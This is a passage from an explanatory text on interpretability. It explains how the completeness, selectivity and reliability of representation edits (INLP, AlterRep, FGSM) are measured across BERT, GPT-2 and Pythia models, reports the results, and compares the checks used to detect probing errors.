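where κ is the share of examples in which the two agree and both values of each are equally common. With κ = 0.9, mean projection would remove **u** + 0.8**v**, which is mostly the right direction but partly the context. As with an ordinary probe of this kind, balancing the data would remove the context's share.

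### How reliable are edits to a model's vectors?

Amnesic probing deletes a property from a representation. Other interventions replace the property's value, for example by changing a subject from singular to plural. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* explains that with any of these interventions, a more powerful edit can change the property more thoroughly but may also do more damage to the rest of the vector. We then can't tell which of the two changed the model's output.

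Canby and colleagues measure both effects with separate "validation" probes, which play no part in the edit. Completeness is how fully the edit changes the intended property. When the aim is to make a subject plural, it equals the probability that the validation probe gives to "plural" afterwards. When the aim is to delete number altogether, the probe should be undecided, and

completeness = 1 − 2 × |P(plural) − 0.5|.

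If the probe still gives "plural" a probability of 0.8, completeness is 0.4.

Selectivity measures how little the edit affects other properties. Hewitt and Liang use the same word for a different measure, which compares real and random labels. Here, selectivity is 1 minus the ratio of the change in a validation probe's prediction for another property to the largest possible change. If that probe gave "singular" a probability of 0.9 before the edit and 0.45 after it, the change is 0.45 out of a possible 0.9, so selectivity is 1 − 0.45/0.9 = 0.5.

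To combine the two measures, they take the harmonic mean, which they call reliability:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity).

An edit that changes nothing has selectivity of 1 but completeness near 0, so its reliability is also near 0. An edit with completeness of 0.9 and selectivity of 0.5 has reliability of 0.64.

The experiments covered five language models and used sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door". The edits targeted the number of the subject, "boy", and should leave the other property, the number of the noun just before the verb, "keys", unchanged. The table gives the best reliability in each model's final layer for the three methods that Canby and colleagues tested on all five models.

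| Model | INLP (linear removal) | AlterRep (linear replacement) | FGSM (nonlinear replacement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.464 | 0.835 | 0.552 |
| GPT-2 | 0.106 | 0.427 | 0.958 |
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 0.739 | 0.717 | 0.934 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 0.841 | 0.597 | 0.920 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 0.751 | 0.519 | 0.951 |

AlterRep builds on INLP and pushes each vector across the linear probes' boundaries. FGSM (fast gradient sign method) trains a small neural network as the probe and shifts every entry of the vector in the direction that makes the probe predict the new value.

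Making any of the methods stronger generally raised completeness and lowered selectivity, but the size of this tradeoff varied a lot. FGSM's reliability of 0.958 on GPT-2 means that its completeness and selectivity were both above 0.91. INLP's reliability was 0.106, so at least one of its two scores must have been 0.106 or lower. That score was probably completeness, since the linear removal methods tended to be much more selective than complete.

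Nonlinear methods were more reliable than linear ones in every model and layer except the last three layers of BERT. The validation probes were also nonlinear, which could have favoured edits made with a similar probe. Canby and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on BERT and the smallest Pythia model with linear validation probes, and the ranking of the methods barely changed.

More complete edits also had a larger effect on the models' choice of verb, as we would expect if the models use the subject's number. But the size of the effect is a poor guide to how good an edit is. On the smallest Pythia model, the nonlinear methods changed the verb most at strengths beyond their most reliable setting, where completeness was nearly perfect but selectivity was much lower. A researcher who chose the strength with the largest effect would also have damaged the other noun's number.

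Canby and colleagues broke the correlation between the two nouns for the validation probes but not for the editing probes, because researchers often can't do so in practice. A low selectivity score can therefore show that an edit relied on the wrong noun. This means the score can detect a spurious correlation, as long as researchers have labelled the correlated property.

These scores cover only one other property, and about 83% of the sentences had no noun of the relevant kind before the verb. An edit could therefore damage tense or the meaning of the subject and still appear perfectly selective. Validation probes are also classifiers, so an edit designed to make one probe misclassify might do the same to another without changing what the model uses. The effect on the verb makes this less likely for the stronger edits, but it does not show how much of the effect came from number alone.

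Kumar and colleagues' criticism may apply less to the better methods. Canby and colleagues point out that earlier tests of the problem covered only linear removal and measured whether a model could be retrained to use the property afterwards. Researchers who want to explain an existing model need to know whether it already uses the property.

### Which check for which error?

The last row covers the counterfactual test sentences described earlier, for comparison.

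| Check | Error it can detect | Would it detect a spurious correlation? |
|---|---|---|
| Control task | The probe is flexible enough to memorise a label for each word. | No. The cue raises accuracy on real labels but not on random ones. |
| Description length | The probe needs many examples to reach its accuracy, as when it memorises. | No. A cue that is easy to learn shortens the description. |
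| Conditional probing | The vector adds nothing to a simpler baseline. | Only if the baseline includes the cue. |
| Untrained model | The accuracy does not depend on the model's training. | Not reliably. Training can make the cue easier to detect. |
| Latent causal probing | The probe works out the answer for itself. | Only if the cue is equally useful under the alternative rules. |
| Training data with a constant property | The model records the property without needing it. | No. The probe may still be detecting something correlated with the property. |
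| Amnesic probing | The model does not use a property that a probe can predict. | No. The edit may remove the cue along with the property. |
| Validation probes | An edit is incomplete or changes other properties. | Yes, for the other properties that researchers test. |
| Counterfactual test sentences | The probe relies on context that the edit leaves unchanged. | Yes, including cues that nobody has identified. |
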